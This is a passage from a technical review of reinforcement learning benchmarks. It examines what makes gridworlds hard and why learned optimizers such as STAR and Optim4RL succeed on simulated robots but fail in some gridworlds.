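An entropy bonus works poorly with actions that do nothing, because it encourages the agent to try them as often as any others. When no object is within reach, ten of the 18 actions (the nine collecting actions and staying put) leave the agent where it is, so the policy with the highest entropy stands still on more than half its steps.

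Added actions affect exploration by changing the chance of making a useful move. In Deep Sea, the agent has to move right at every step to reach the reward, and a random agent does so with probability 1/2 per step. Adding two actions that both move the agent left lowers this probability to 1/4. In a grid of size 10, the chance of reaching the reward then falls from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in a million. If one of the added actions moved left and the other right, the agent would also have four actions, but its chance of success would not change.

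Colosseum's version of DoorKey, a grid with a locked door between two rooms, has five actions, compared with three in the empty grid. The two extra actions, picking up the key and opening the door, waste a step outside a few states. Picking up the key works only when the agent is correctly placed in front of it, and opening the door works in a single state.

Theory gives a smaller figure for the effect of extra actions. For tabular agents in episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and T total steps of experience, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(HSAT) in every world. Doubling the number of actions raises this lower bound by about 41%. The bound applies to the hardest worlds of a given size, and a gridworld where most of the new actions do nothing is easier. The suite of Lan and colleagues can't be used to test how optimizers respond to the number of actions, since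 all six of its worlds have nine.

### Twenty bits of noise

Oh and colleagues' delayed chain with 20 random bits has many possible observations, but the decision is simple. One of the two useful bits shows which action is correct, and the other shows whether the agent has chosen it.

There are 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible observations, of which about 2.1 million can occur at the start of an episode, before the agent has chosen. A lifetime lasts 2 million steps, enough for 400,000 episodes in the shortest chains and about 67,000 in the longest. An agent that used a table with one row per observation would see at most 19% of the possible opening observations in its lifetime, and about 3% in the longest chains, so it would rarely get to use what it had learned.

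A linear policy can solve the problem with 22 weights and a constant for each action. The weights for the 20 random bits should all be 0. The agent can learn this fairly quickly because the useful bit, together with the agent's action, predicts the result perfectly. Over 64 episodes, a random bit would typically show a correlation of only about 0.125 by chance, and the largest of the 20 would usually stay below about 0.3.

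This chain therefore tests whether an agent can learn to ignore irrelevant input, although the delay before the reward can still make learning difficult. Comparing it with the ordinary short chain, which has the same range of lengths, would help to separate these two effects, but Oh and colleagues use a table for the ordinary chain and a network with 16 hidden units for this one. The Behaviour Suite's experiment with added irrelevant bits avoids this mismatch.

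### Is it the size or the network?

Lan and colleagues use different types of network for the two grid sizes. In the small worlds, a dense layer takes the picture of the grid as input, and each of its 32 units has its own weight for every cell and object. In the big worlds, a convolutional layer first slides 16 filters, each covering a 2 by 2 patch, over the grid, and a dense layer with 32 outputs combines the results.

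Convolution uses the same filter weights at every position, so part of what the network learns about an object in one place carries over to other places, but the dense layer after it has separate weights for each position. The dense layer for a small world has 1,568 parameters, while the layers for a dense big world have about 49,000 to 60,000, depending on how the convolution treats the edges. An optimizer in a big world therefore updates over 30 times as many parameters, in a different type of network.

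Optim4RL, the learned optimizer of Lan and colleagues, reaches a return of about 32 in small_dense_long and about 23 in big_dense_long. The worlds alone don't explain the lower return in the big one, because a skilled agent could collect a reward about every four steps in either, and the big world has fewer bad objects for its area (one per 58 cells, compared with one per 24). The agents probably learned less well in the big world, but the cause could be the number of states, the extra objects or the network.

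Using a dense network in both worlds would not remove the problem, because the bigger picture alone would give the network almost ten times as many weights. The same convolutional network could learn in both worlds if the small room were drawn inside a 9 by 13 picture, with walls around it and two empty object layers.

The random gridworlds of Oh and colleagues have a similar problem because their networks also differ. Dense and Long Horizon use a convolutional layer with 16 filters and a dense layer with 32 units, while the two 5 by 7 worlds use only the dense layer. Very Dense has the fewest states of the five but by far the largest network, with three convolutional layers and a dense layer of 256 units. Ranking these worlds by number of states therefore gives little evidence of how size affects learning.

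### Does size measure difficulty?

Conserva and Rauber divide difficulty into *visitation complexity*, which is how hard it is to reach all the states, and *estimation complexity*, which is how hard it is to work out the best policy from the data collected. A larger world usually raises both, but how much depends on how the states connect and where the rewards are.

A common measure of visitation complexity is the *diameter*:

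$$D = \max_{s_1 \neq s_2}\ \min_{\pi}\ T^{\pi}_{s_1 \to s_2}$$

Here T is the expected number of steps policy π takes to get from state s₁ to state s₂. The diameter is the longest trip between any two states when the agent takes the best route. With diagonal moves, it is 5 on an empty 4 by 6 grid and 12 on an empty 9 by 13 grid.

The diameter can be misleading when objects reappear at random. To reach a state where the good object lies in a particular corner, an agent in the small world has to keep collecting the object until it lands there, which takes about 24 collections, or roughly 100 steps. The diameter includes these steps even though the agent never needs to do this to earn reward.

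For estimation complexity, one measure uses the *sub-optimality gap* of each action:

$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s,a) is the return from taking action a first and playing optimally afterwards. The gap, Δ, is V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), and a small gap makes a bad action hard to recognise. In the twelve-cell grid with γ = 0.9, walking into a wall delays the coin by one step. The gap for this action is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066, at the start, which is five moves from the coin. In a larger grid, it is about 0.014 at 20 moves from the coin. The measure adds up 1/Δ over all state-action pairs with a nonzero gap, so it rises with the number of states and their distance from reward.

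To test these measures, Conserva and Rauber enlarged worlds from five families and compared the measures with the regret of a strong tabular agent, which they tuned separately for each world. They compared growth rates only, since they had rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1. In the empty grid, where the agent has to turn before it can change direction, both the diameter and the sum of 1/Δ grew almost in proportion to the number of states. Regret grew faster than either. Across the families, with fixed-length episodes and no added randomness, the number of states had very different effects:

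| Family | Growth of regret with the number of states |
|---|---|
| Empty grid with turning | clearly faster than in proportion |
| RiverSwim | clearly faster than in proportion |
| SimpleGrid, without turning | slightly faster than in proportion |
| FrozenLake | slower than in proportion |
| Deep Sea | almost none |

Increasing the size of Deep Sea adds little difficulty for the agents in this test because they explore systematically. For a random agent, every extra row halves the chance of success. When the environment replaced 10% of the agent's moves with random ones, regret in Deep Sea grew almost in proportion to size. Difficulty therefore depends on the agent and the amount of randomness as well as the number of states.

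Layout matters too. In Colosseum, DQN had an average regret of 0.08 in empty grids and 0.29 in grids of rooms joined by narrow passages. Results for the rooms varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 0.32 to 0.48.

The follow-up study with DQN quantified how well such measures predict results for networks. The team fitted linear models that predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the sum of 1/Δ and the effective horizon, as well as the type of world and the type of input, and reported R², the share of the variation in regret that a model explains.

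| Worlds and inputs in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| All worlds, both inputs | 0.09 |
| All worlds, vector input only | 0.6 |
| All worlds, image input only | 0.3 |
| FrozenLake only | 0.96 |
| Breakout only | 0.92 |
| Freeway only | 0.67 |
| Simple grids only | 0.42 |

The measures work reasonably well when the agent receives a vector describing the state, but much less well when it receives an image. High values for a single type of world are partly due to the model having separate coefficients for that type, which makes it more flexible. In Freeway, only the type of input had a statistically significant effect. In the simple grids, the diameter was significant, but the model missed the effect of penalties, which the diameter doesn't account for.

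DQN had higher regret with images than with vectors in the simple grids, but higher regret with vectors in Freeway and Breakout. The study used a convolutional network for images and a dense one for vectors, so the effects of input and network can't be separated, as in the suite of Lan and colleagues. Whichever caused the difference, the number of states is still a poor guide to difficulty. The team also repeated the experiments with PPO, and its performance had a correlation of 0.81 with DQN's.

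### New layouts and larger grids

A trained agent may also have to act in worlds it has never seen. Random object positions test a simple form of this, since almost every state in a big world is new to the agent. But the grids of Oh and Lan have no inner walls, so the routes never change. To test new layouts, a researcher can generate many levels, train the agent on some and test it on the rest. The gap between its scores on the two groups shows how much it relied on memorising the training levels.

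A generator can supply enough levels. There are about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to place 15 walls on an 11 by 11 grid, although some of them cut off parts of the grid. The more important choice is how the held-out levels differ from the training levels. Held-out levels from the same generator test new arrangements of familiar features. If the agent trains on grids of up to 8 by 8 cells and is tested on larger ones, it also has to handle longer routes and positions it has never been in.

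Many agents can't be tested on a larger grid because their network accepts only one input size. Padding every level to the largest size solves this, but then the network has weights for cells that were only padding during training. In MiniGrid, a widely used gridworld library, agents by default see only the 7 by 7 cells in front of them. Their input is the same size in any grid, but they can't see distant goals and may need memory to find them.

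### Which goals does a trained agent miss?

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied networks whose four inputs are the coordinates of the agent and its goal. The agent moves up, down, left or right and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Dash trained the agent for 500 episodes, each with a random start and goal, and then tested every start-goal pair in the same grid.

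An 8 by 8 grid has 64 × 63, or 4,032, such combinations, so the agent trained on at most 12% of them. A 12 by 12 grid has 20,592, so 500 episodes cover at most 2.4%. The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of cells. The test therefore mostly measures whether the network generalises to new combinations in a familiar grid.

On average, the agents in the 8 by 8 grid succeeded in 44% of combinations. Across 20 runs with identical settings, the success rate ranged from 26% to 67%. More frequent sampling of goals at the edge of the grid raised success on those goals from 31% to 34%, but lowered it on the other goals from 40% to 37%.

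To find out why some goals fail, Dash fixes one goal and draws an arrow from each cell to the cell that the trained agent would enter next. Each cell has exactly one outgoing arrow, so the drawing is a *functional graph*. Following the arrows from any cell leads to the goal, to another cell where the agent stays stuck, or into a loop. The cells that lead to the same end point or loop form its *basin*.

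The *local goal support* of a goal is the share of its neighbouring cells whose arrow points into it. If the support is 0, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell, because the last step of every route starts in a neighbouring cell. Even if the support is 1, the agent may reach the goal only from the neighbouring cells, because every other cell may lead into a loop.

Dash counted a goal as a failure if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starting cells. A simple rule predicts failure when local goal support is at most 0.5. In the 8 by 8 grid, 92% of the goals the rule flagged were failures, and it flagged 93% of all failures. The rule worked nearly as well in the other four settings, which included a different learning method, a 12 by 12 grid and a grid with a narrow passage.

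| Neighbours whose arrow points into the goal | Share of goals that fail, range over five settings |
|---|---|
| Half or fewer | 83% to 94% |
| More than half, but not all | 27% to 70% |
| All | 1% to 11% |

The way agents learn probably explains part of this pattern. With one-step bootstrapping, the value of a goal spreads outwards from the cells next to it, so an agent that hasn't learned the right move in those cells will seldom have learned a good route from further away. The rule needs the trained policy, so it can't predict failures before training, but it checks at most four cells for each goal instead of running the agent from every starting cell.

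Dash also sorted all 7,760 graphs by their basins. In 54% of them, a single wrong end point captured at least half the cells and more than the goal did, and agents reached the goal from only 7% of starts on average. In another 25%, the cells were split among several end points, and the success rate was 24%. The goal captured at least three-quarters of the cells in only 17% of the graphs.

The short training may explain much of these failure rates. An agent gets 500 network updates, one per episode, and sees each goal about eight times in the 8 by 8 grid and three to four times in the 12 by 12 grid. Training for longer would show which failures persist.

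Dash trained and tested each agent on the same grid, so the results don't show how well an agent trained on a small grid would do on a larger one. The network would need no changes for this test because its input is coordinates rather than an image. Running an agent trained on the 8 by 8 grid in the 12 by 12 grid, and comparing local goal support for goals inside and outside the original area, would show whether it fails to recognise the new goals or loses its way on the longer routes.

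## Why can an optimizer succeed on a simulated robot and fail in a gridworld?

The difficulties described so far come from the environment, the agent's network or how the agent explores. Lan and colleagues tested the optimizer instead, changing it while keeping each task fixed. Their comparison is the main evidence that an optimizer can fail in a gridworld in a way that doesn't show up on a simulated robot.

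The four tasks were Catch, a gridworld and two simulated robots. In Catch, a short game from the Behaviour Suite, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a small grid to catch a falling ball. The gridworld, big_dense_long, has 13 by 9 cells and episodes of at most 500 steps. The robots, simulated in Brax, are the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid. Agents trained for 500,000 steps in Catch, 30 million in the gridworld and 100 million on each robot.

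Lan and colleagues meta-trained four learned optimizers on each task separately, then tested each one on the task it had trained on, with 10 runs per test. They estimated the Ant curve for the fifth, VeLO, from Metz and Harrison's published figure instead of running it themselves.

| Optimizer | Catch | big_dense_long | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and RMSProp (hand-designed) | learn | learn | learn | learn |
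| Optim4RL | learns faster than Adam and RMSProp | learns | matches Adam and RMSProp | learns |
| STAR | learns faster than Adam and RMSProp | fails | matches Adam and RMSProp | unstable, collapses at the end |
| L2LGD² | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| LinearOptim | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| VeLO | not tested | not tested | well below Adam | not tested |

L2LGD² and LinearOptim failed on Ant, as they did everywhere else, and VeLO stayed well below Adam. Only STAR succeeded on Ant and failed in the gridworld, so the evidence that gridworlds reveal failures that simulated robots miss comes from one optimizer. STAR also broke down on Humanoid. The two robots together would therefore have revealed every failure the gridworld did, although the gridworld needed less than a third of the steps.

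STAR doesn't fail in every gridworld either. It doesn't fail in Catch, which takes place on a grid, and in an earlier version of the paper Lan and colleagues found that it matched Adam and RMSProp in small_dense_short. The tests in small_dense_short and big_dense_long differ in cap, world size, number of objects and the type of network the agent uses, so the two results don't show which of these makes STAR fail. Lan and colleagues report no STAR results for the other four worlds of the suite.

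### How the learned optimizers compute a step

L2LGD² is the recurrent optimizer that Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed in 2016. A small network with a memory takes the gradient of one parameter and directly outputs the change to that parameter. The design doesn't tie the output to the direction or size of the gradient, so the network has to learn both during meta-training.

James Harrison, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein designed STAR to fix a common fault of learned optimizers, which often diverge when they run for longer than they did in meta-training. Their paper, *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022), adds a hand-designed step to the learned one:

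$$\text{step} = c_1\, e^{c_2 m_1}\, g_{\text{hand}} \;+\; c_3\, e^{c_4 m_2}\, \frac{d}{v}$$

Here g_hand combines Adam with a second method that keeps several momentum terms that decay at different rates. A network with about 200 weights outputs the learned direction d and the factors m₁ and m₂, which scale the two parts. Dividing by v, a running estimate of the gradient's size, keeps the learned part in proportion. The c's are constants.

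A case with one parameter shows why the hand-designed part helps. Suppose the loss is ½hθ², where h is its curvature, and the optimizer multiplies the gradient hθ by a fixed α plus a learned p. Each update then multiplies θ by 1 − (α + p)h, and θ stays bounded as long as

$$-\alpha \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{2}{h} - \alpha$$

With h = 1 and α = 0.1, p can be anywhere between −0.1 and 1.9. Without the hand-designed part, the lower limit is 0, so any learned step in the wrong direction makes θ grow.

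The curvature in this argument stays constant, but in reinforcement learning the loss changes as the policy and the critic change. If h rose from 1 to 100, α = 0.1 would be unstable even with p = 0. STAR's running averages can offset such a change, but only as fast as they adapt.

As another safeguard, STAR penalizes large weights in its network during meta-training (weight decay). Lan and colleagues set this penalty to zero because positive values gave much worse results in their tasks. They therefore tested STAR without part of the regularization in its full name, "stabilized through ample regularization".

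VeLO is much larger. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, a recurrent network processes each tensor (a block of the agent's parameters, such as one layer's weights) and generates the weights of a second network, which updates the individual parameters. Its meta-training tasks covered image classifiers, autoencoders and language models. VeLO must also be given the number of training steps in advance.

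Metz and Harrison included no reinforcement learning tasks in that mix, and tested VeLO on Ant to see how far it would generalise. When they used VeLO with PPO, the simulated robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam. When they trained the policy with an evolution strategy instead, the robot learned only to stand still. However, VeLO matched a tuned Adam when training a 200-million-parameter network to imitate recorded play of 46 Atari games. The recordings stay fixed during training, whereas an agent on Ant generates its own data and value targets. This suggests that VeLO's difficulty comes from learning by trial and error, not from games or robots as such.

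The VeLO curve in the four-task comparison isn't directly comparable with the others, because the critic sizes differ. Metz and Harrison gave the critic five layers of 256 units, and Lan and colleagues reduced each layer to 64 units to save memory when they meta-trained their own optimizers on the robots.

Optim4RL takes only the gradient g as input. For each parameter it does the following:

1. A recurrent network reads g and its own memory, and a small network turns the result into a number o₁.
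2. A second recurrent network does the same with g² and produces o₂.
3. The optimizer sets m = sign(g) · exp(o₁) and v = exp(o₂).
4. The parameter changes by

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

The last line has the same form as the Adam and RMSProp updates. If o₁ equals log|g| and o₂ equals the logarithm of the running average of g², the step is exactly the RMSProp step. The exponentials also make it easy to reach a wide range of step sizes, since raising o₁ by 6.9 multiplies the step by about 1,000.

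Because exp(o₁) is always positive, every step goes against the current gradient, and the networks set only the step's size. The published Optim4RL therefore can't keep moving in an old direction for a while after the gradient has reversed, as Adam can, so it doesn't quite include Adam as a special case.

LinearOptim tests how much this form matters. It uses a recurrent network too, but its step is

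$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,(a\,g + b)$$

where the network outputs a and b. It failed on all four tasks. A likely reason is the term b. If g is 0.000001 and a is 1, an error of 0.001 in b is a thousand times as large as the useful part of the step, and it may point the wrong way. Optim4RL can't make this mistake because it multiplies the sign of the gradient and adds nothing to it.

### Gradients that change as the agent learns

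Lan and colleagues attribute the failures to how agent-gradients behave. They trained A2C in big_dense_long with RMSProp, split the 30 million steps into 30 equal parts, and plotted the sizes of all gradients in the first, sixteenth and last parts on a logarithmic scale. At the start the sizes form two peaks. In the middle most gradients are nonzero and lie around 0.001, and at the end a large share are zero. An optimizer that has adapted to one stage may receive quite different inputs in the next.

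Some of the zeros could come from neurons that have stopped responding. The agent's network uses ReLU units, which output 0 for negative input, and a unit that outputs 0 for every observation passes no gradient to its incoming weights. Lan and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened.

For comparison, they trained nearly the same network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the gradients of each stage were from those of the whole run. This distance is the average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

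| Distance from the whole run (× 10⁻⁴) | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.06 | 0.72 | 1.42 |
| big_dense_long | 7.16 | 1.17 | 6.80 |

All three distances are larger in the gridworld, but they scale with the size of the gradients, so doubling every gradient would double the distances without making the task any less stable. Comparing distances within each row avoids this problem. The distance at the end is about twice the distance in the middle for MNIST and nearly six times in the gridworld. MNIST gradients differ mostly at the start and then settle, while gridworld gradients are as unusual at the end as at the beginning.

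This comparison is between a gridworld and supervised learning. It doesn't include a robot, so it can't explain why STAR succeeded on Ant and failed in the gridworld. In the earlier version of the paper, Lan and colleagues plotted the gradients from several Brax tasks. The gradient sizes for Humanoid overlapped heavily with those for big_dense_long, but the sizes for Ant did not. STAR failed on Humanoid and big_dense_long and succeeded on Ant, so its success may depend on the kind of gradients a task produces rather than on whether the task is a gridworld or a simulated robot. Two robots are too few to establish this, and overlap in the plots is a loose criterion.

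The earlier version also describes a third problem, the range of the gradients. Their absolute values lie between 0 and 1 but span many orders of magnitude. To show that this is hard for a network, the team collected all the gradients from a run in big_dense_long and trained a small recurrent network to output its input. The network came within 10% of the input for only about 75% of the gradients, compared with 100% of uniformly distributed random numbers. When it received the sign and logarithm of each gradient instead, accuracy rose to 90%.

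Much of this may come from training the network to minimise squared error, which hardly penalises a mistake on a tiny gradient. If the correct answer is 0.000001 and the network outputs 0.00001, the output is ten times too large but the squared error is below 10⁻¹⁰. Any task with many tiny gradients would cause the same problem, including a robot task. The published version drops the experiment and feeds the raw gradient to Optim4RL, whose exponentials already handle a wide range of magnitudes.

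Noise is the other part of the explanation. In the digit task, the correct label of an image never changes, but in reinforcement learning the critic's bootstrapped targets are noisy and shift as the policy changes. Lan and colleagues describe a vicious spiral in which a poor optimizer produces a poor policy, which collects poor data, which gives meta-training a poor signal for improving the optimizer. Meta-training also minimises a loss, and a lower loss isn't a reliable sign of a higher return.

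Goldie and colleagues give independent evidence that changes during training matter to an optimizer. Their learned optimizer, OPEN, receives extra inputs, including how much of the training run has passed and how inactive each neuron has become. They removed one input at a time, meta-trained 17 optimizers for each version on a shortened Breakout from MinAtar, and tested each in 64 runs. Removing the training-progress input lowered the return, while removing the inactivity input lowered it drastically and left more neurons inactive. Breakout is neither a robot task nor one of the gridworlds of Oh or Lan, so the problem doesn't seem limited to those settings.

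### Pipeline training

If all the agents in meta-training start together, the optimizer receives only early gradients at first and only late ones at the end. By the time it has adapted to late gradients, it may have lost what it learned about early ones. Lan and colleagues designed *pipeline training* to prevent this.

One method trains n agents side by side, each with its own task and optimizer memory, and restarts each agent every m iterations, with the restarts evenly staggered. With n = 3 and m = 3, for example, agent 1 restarts at iterations 0, 3 and 6, agent 2 at 1, 4 and 7, and agent 3 at 2, 5 and 8. At iteration 3, agent 1 has just begun training, agent 3 is midway through and agent 2 is at the end. At iteration 4 the agents have changed stages, but the mixture is the same. The optimizer therefore receives gradients from every stage of training at every iteration.

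The real runs used 2,048 agents on the robots and 512 in big_dense_long, with m between 72 and 576. The choice of m matters because an agent that restarts too soon never reaches the late stage, which has many zeros.

Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL with and without the technique:

| Task | With pipeline training | Without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| small_dense_long | 32.22 ± 0.52 | 30.64 ± 0.69 | 5% |
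| big_dense_long | 23.10 ± 0.31 | 22.47 ± 0.51 | 3% |
| Ant | 6421 ± 355 | 5038 ± 235 | 27% |
| Humanoid | 8440 ± 364 | 6557 ± 1055 | 29% |

The figures are average returns over 10 runs with 90% confidence intervals, and the two intervals for big_dense_long overlap. The team developed the technique after looking at gradients from that world, but it mattered least there. Someone who tested it only in gridworlds could reasonably have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Tests on the simulated robots showed the effect of this part of an optimizer's design more clearly.

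The table also weakens the gradient explanation a little. If shifting gradients were the main reason learned optimizers fail in big_dense_long, pipeline training, which evens them out, should have helped more there. But Optim4RL's formula may already handle the shift well enough on the grids. Testing this would require removing pipeline training from an optimizer without such a formula. STAR would be a poor candidate because it failed in big_dense_long even with pipeline training.

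### What a walking robot leaves untested

Locomotion tasks such as Ant lack several difficulties that gridworld designers build in. For example, they give a reward at every step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, as forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus a penalty for effort. An agent that moves slightly faster immediately gets slightly more reward.

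One study, in which a language model writes extra rewards to guide PPO, shows how simulated robots differ from a gridworld with sparse rewards. In an 8 by 8 grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, PPO succeeded in 2.3% of episodes with the original reward. Automatic checks on the success rate helped the language model improve its rewards, and success rose to 97.6%. The same checks raised false alarms on simulated walking robots, which have no clear moment of success.

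Sparse reward can't explain STAR's failure, however, because reward is plentiful in big_dense_long and the comparison includes none of the suite's sparse worlds. Whether sparse reward separates good optimizers from bad ones is still unknown.

Locomotion also has surprisingly simple solutions. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) solved a range of standard tasks with linear policies, in which each action is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, and got results competitive with neural networks. They also found that the usual training and test conditions were so narrow that agents learned one particular movement instead of a general skill, and that starting from more varied positions helped.

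In 2018 Mania and colleagues also did without gradients. Their method, Augmented Random Search, randomly changes the weights of a linear policy and keeps the changes that work. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) reports that Augmented Random Search performed about as well overall as other methods on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that relying on only a few simulated benchmarks encourages overfitting to them, and suggests that successful policies may exploit the simulator's approximations more than they learn to walk sensibly.

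Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensors. Each joint follows a wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here q is the joint's target position, a is the size of the swing, φ is its timing and b is its centre. The phase θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and another while it pushes, and all joints share these two speeds. A search method adjusts these numbers, about a dozen per robot, using only the total reward of each episode.

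Across five MuJoCo tasks, including Ant, the waves performed about as well as PPO after a million steps. They did better than DDPG, an older method, but worse than SAC, the strongest. PPO's networks had on average 800 times as many parameters as the waves.

In big_dense_long, a policy that ignores its observations has an expected return of about 0, whatever path it follows. The good and bad objects are equally numerous, respawn at the same rate and land in random cells, so the policy hits both about equally often. Trained agents reach about 23. An agent therefore has to respond to its observations to solve the gridworld, whereas a policy that ignores them can do tolerably well on Ant.

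A task with many acceptable solutions may tolerate imprecise updates from an optimizer, but the evidence for this is indirect. Raffin and colleagues built the rhythm of walking into their policy, whereas a neural network has to learn it. They also compared scores after a million steps, while Lan and colleagues trained for 100 million. L2LGD², LinearOptim and VeLO failed on Ant, so not every optimizer works even there. Humanoid, where STAR collapsed, wasn't among the five tasks that Raffin and colleagues tested.

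Some continuous-control tasks also need a long horizon. For Swimmer, a simple simulated swimmer, Raffin and colleagues followed earlier work and raised the learning algorithms' discount factor to 0.9999. This gives a discount horizon of 10,000 steps, 50 times the one Lan and colleagues used in their gridworlds. SAC still did not beat the waves on this task.

### One gridworld, two learning algorithms

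The experiments on big_dense_long and Ant differ in more than the environment. The big_dense_long agents learn with A2C and the Ant agents with PPO, whose clipping may make it less sensitive to a mediocre optimizer. The networks, the number of parallel environments and the learning rates also differ. At least in the earlier version of the paper, the optimizer was also meta-trained to reduce only the policy's part of the loss on the grids, but the whole PPO loss on the robots.

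A cleaner test would be to run STAR with PPO in big_dense_long and with A2C on Ant. If STAR failed in the gridworld with both algorithms and succeeded on Ant with both, the environment would be the likely cause. Lan and colleagues haven't reported either run.

The ten runs per task also can't rule out an unlucky meta-training run, because all ten test the same fixed optimizer on different agents. Meta-training STAR was unreliable on the robots too. Numerical errors (values becoming too large or undefined) ended it in more than 80% of the settings Lan and colleagues tried on Humanoid and more than 50% on Ant, even with limits on gradient size. The other learned optimizers they meta-trained there seldom had this problem.

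STAR's good result on Ant therefore comes from the settings in which meta-training did not crash. Checking how often it crashed, as well as the best curve, would have revealed STAR's weakness on the robots without any gridworld experiments.

Optim4RL has performed less well elsewhere. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained it with PPO on Ant and four MinAtar games, and found that it did not consistently beat hand-designed optimizers. They add that the same was true in Lan and colleagues' tests. OPEN did better than Optim4RL in all five tasks, and significantly better than every other optimizer in three of the MinAtar games.

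Goldie and colleagues ran Optim4RL with a learning rate one-tenth of Adam's, a value they borrowed from the practice for a similar optimizer because tuning it would have taken too much compute. They note that meta-training can partly compensate, but a poorly chosen rate could well hurt an optimizer whose every step is proportional to it. They also meta-trained each optimizer only once. Their results are compatible with those of Lan and colleagues, who mainly claim that Optim4RL learns on every task, whereas Goldie and colleagues ask whether it improves on Adam.

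### Muon, Celo2 and the learning rate

Recent work on other optimizers shows that tuning can easily create or remove a difference between them. Muon, a popular alternative to Adam, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, a variant of Adam, in training language models on long tasks with sparse reward.

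The ranking of the optimizers depended on their learning rates. In one comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, Muon with a high learning rate learned earlier than a well-tuned AdamW, but the areas under their learning curves were almost the same. If the study had tried only one learning rate for each optimizer, it could have reported a clear advantage that would have disappeared with better tuning.

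The study also tested whether the optimizer's effect depends on how the learning algorithm assigns credit to individual steps, and found little interaction. That makes the mismatch between A2C and PPO slightly less worrying, although language models on long tasks differ greatly from small agents in a gridworld.

Tuning was uneven in the four-task comparison. According to the earlier version of the paper, Adam and RMSProp used the best of six learning rates in each task. The learned optimizers had one fixed rate for the agent, and the search varied the meta-training settings instead. With a different rate, STAR might not have failed in big_dense_long.

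Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *CELO2*, made the learning rate a deliberate part of the design. Their learned optimizer, Celo2, leaves the rate to the user and learns only the direction of the update. A small network proposes a change Δ for each tensor, and the optimizer then rescales it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{rms}(\Delta)}$$

Dividing Δ by its root mean square over all the tensor's entries cancels the scale of the network's output, so the typical step size is always the learning rate η. The full version also applies the same adjustment as Muon to the network's proposal before rescaling it.

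Celo2 was meta-trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on four small image-classification tasks, with no reinforcement learning. Moudgil and colleagues then used it to train PPO agents on Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders for 10 million steps per game, with five random seeds. It performed about as well as AdamW, while VeLO levelled off at a much lower return, as it had on Ant. They call the games Atari, but the flattened observations and the network's two layers of 64 units suggest they used the simplified MinAtar versions.

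The learning rates tested for both optimizers ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001. AdamW did best at 0.001, the top of that range, in all three games, so a higher rate might have improved it further. Celo2 did best at rates below 0.001.

Celo2 succeeded in reinforcement learning without having been trained on its gradients, which suggests that STAR and VeLO failed in large part because of the size of their steps rather than because the gradients were unfamiliar. STAR multiplies its learned part by an exponential that can grow without a fixed limit, which may be why it so often ran into numerical errors. When Moudgil and colleagues tried a similar multiplier in Celo2, the results on language modelling got worse. However, Optim4RL also uses exponentials and trained without such errors, so the multiplier alone can't explain them.

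No one has reported running Celo2 in the gridworlds of Oh or Lan. One with sparse rewards would be a demanding test because the gradient carries almost no signal until the agent finds its first reward. Adam's steps shrink when successive gradients cancel out, but Celo2 would keep changing the network at the full rate. This could ruin the policy before it has learned anything, or it could work as a crude form of exploration, much like the noise that OPEN adds on purpose in Deep Sea.

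## Do optimizers and learning rules trained in gridworlds work elsewhere?

Apart from VeLO, the learned optimizers in the four-task comparison were each tested on the task they were trained on. In a harder test, researchers have meta-trained update rules and optimizers in gridworlds, frozen them and used them to train new agents on Atari games or simulated robots. The new agents usually learn, but they rarely do better than agents trained with a well-tuned standard method.

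### Learned Policy Gradient on Atari

Oh and colleagues call their learned update rule Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). It moves the agent's parameters θ in the direction

$$\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\;-\;\alpha_y\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here y is the agent's prediction, a vector of 30 numbers, D_KL measures how far y is from its target ŷ, and α_y sets the weight of the second term. LPG is a recurrent network that outputs π̂ and ŷ. It processes each 20-step stretch backwards, so a reward at the end can affect the targets for earlier steps. In A2C, the advantage serves as π̂ and the estimated return as ŷ.

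The network receives the probability the agent gave to its action, but not the agent's observation or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train an agent in a grid with nine moves or an Atari game with a screen and a joystick. Oh and colleagues also clear the network's memory at the end of each episode. This improved transfer in early trials, which they attribute to LPG having fewer chances to exploit patterns specific to the training environments.

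Meta-training LPG on the fifteen toy environments used 960 parallel agents and about 10 billion steps in total, and took about 24 hours on a 16-core TPU. LPG then did better than A2C on most of these environments. A variant that learned only π̂ and kept an ordinary critic did much worse than full LPG and not clearly better than A2C, so most of the gain came from learning what the agent should predict.

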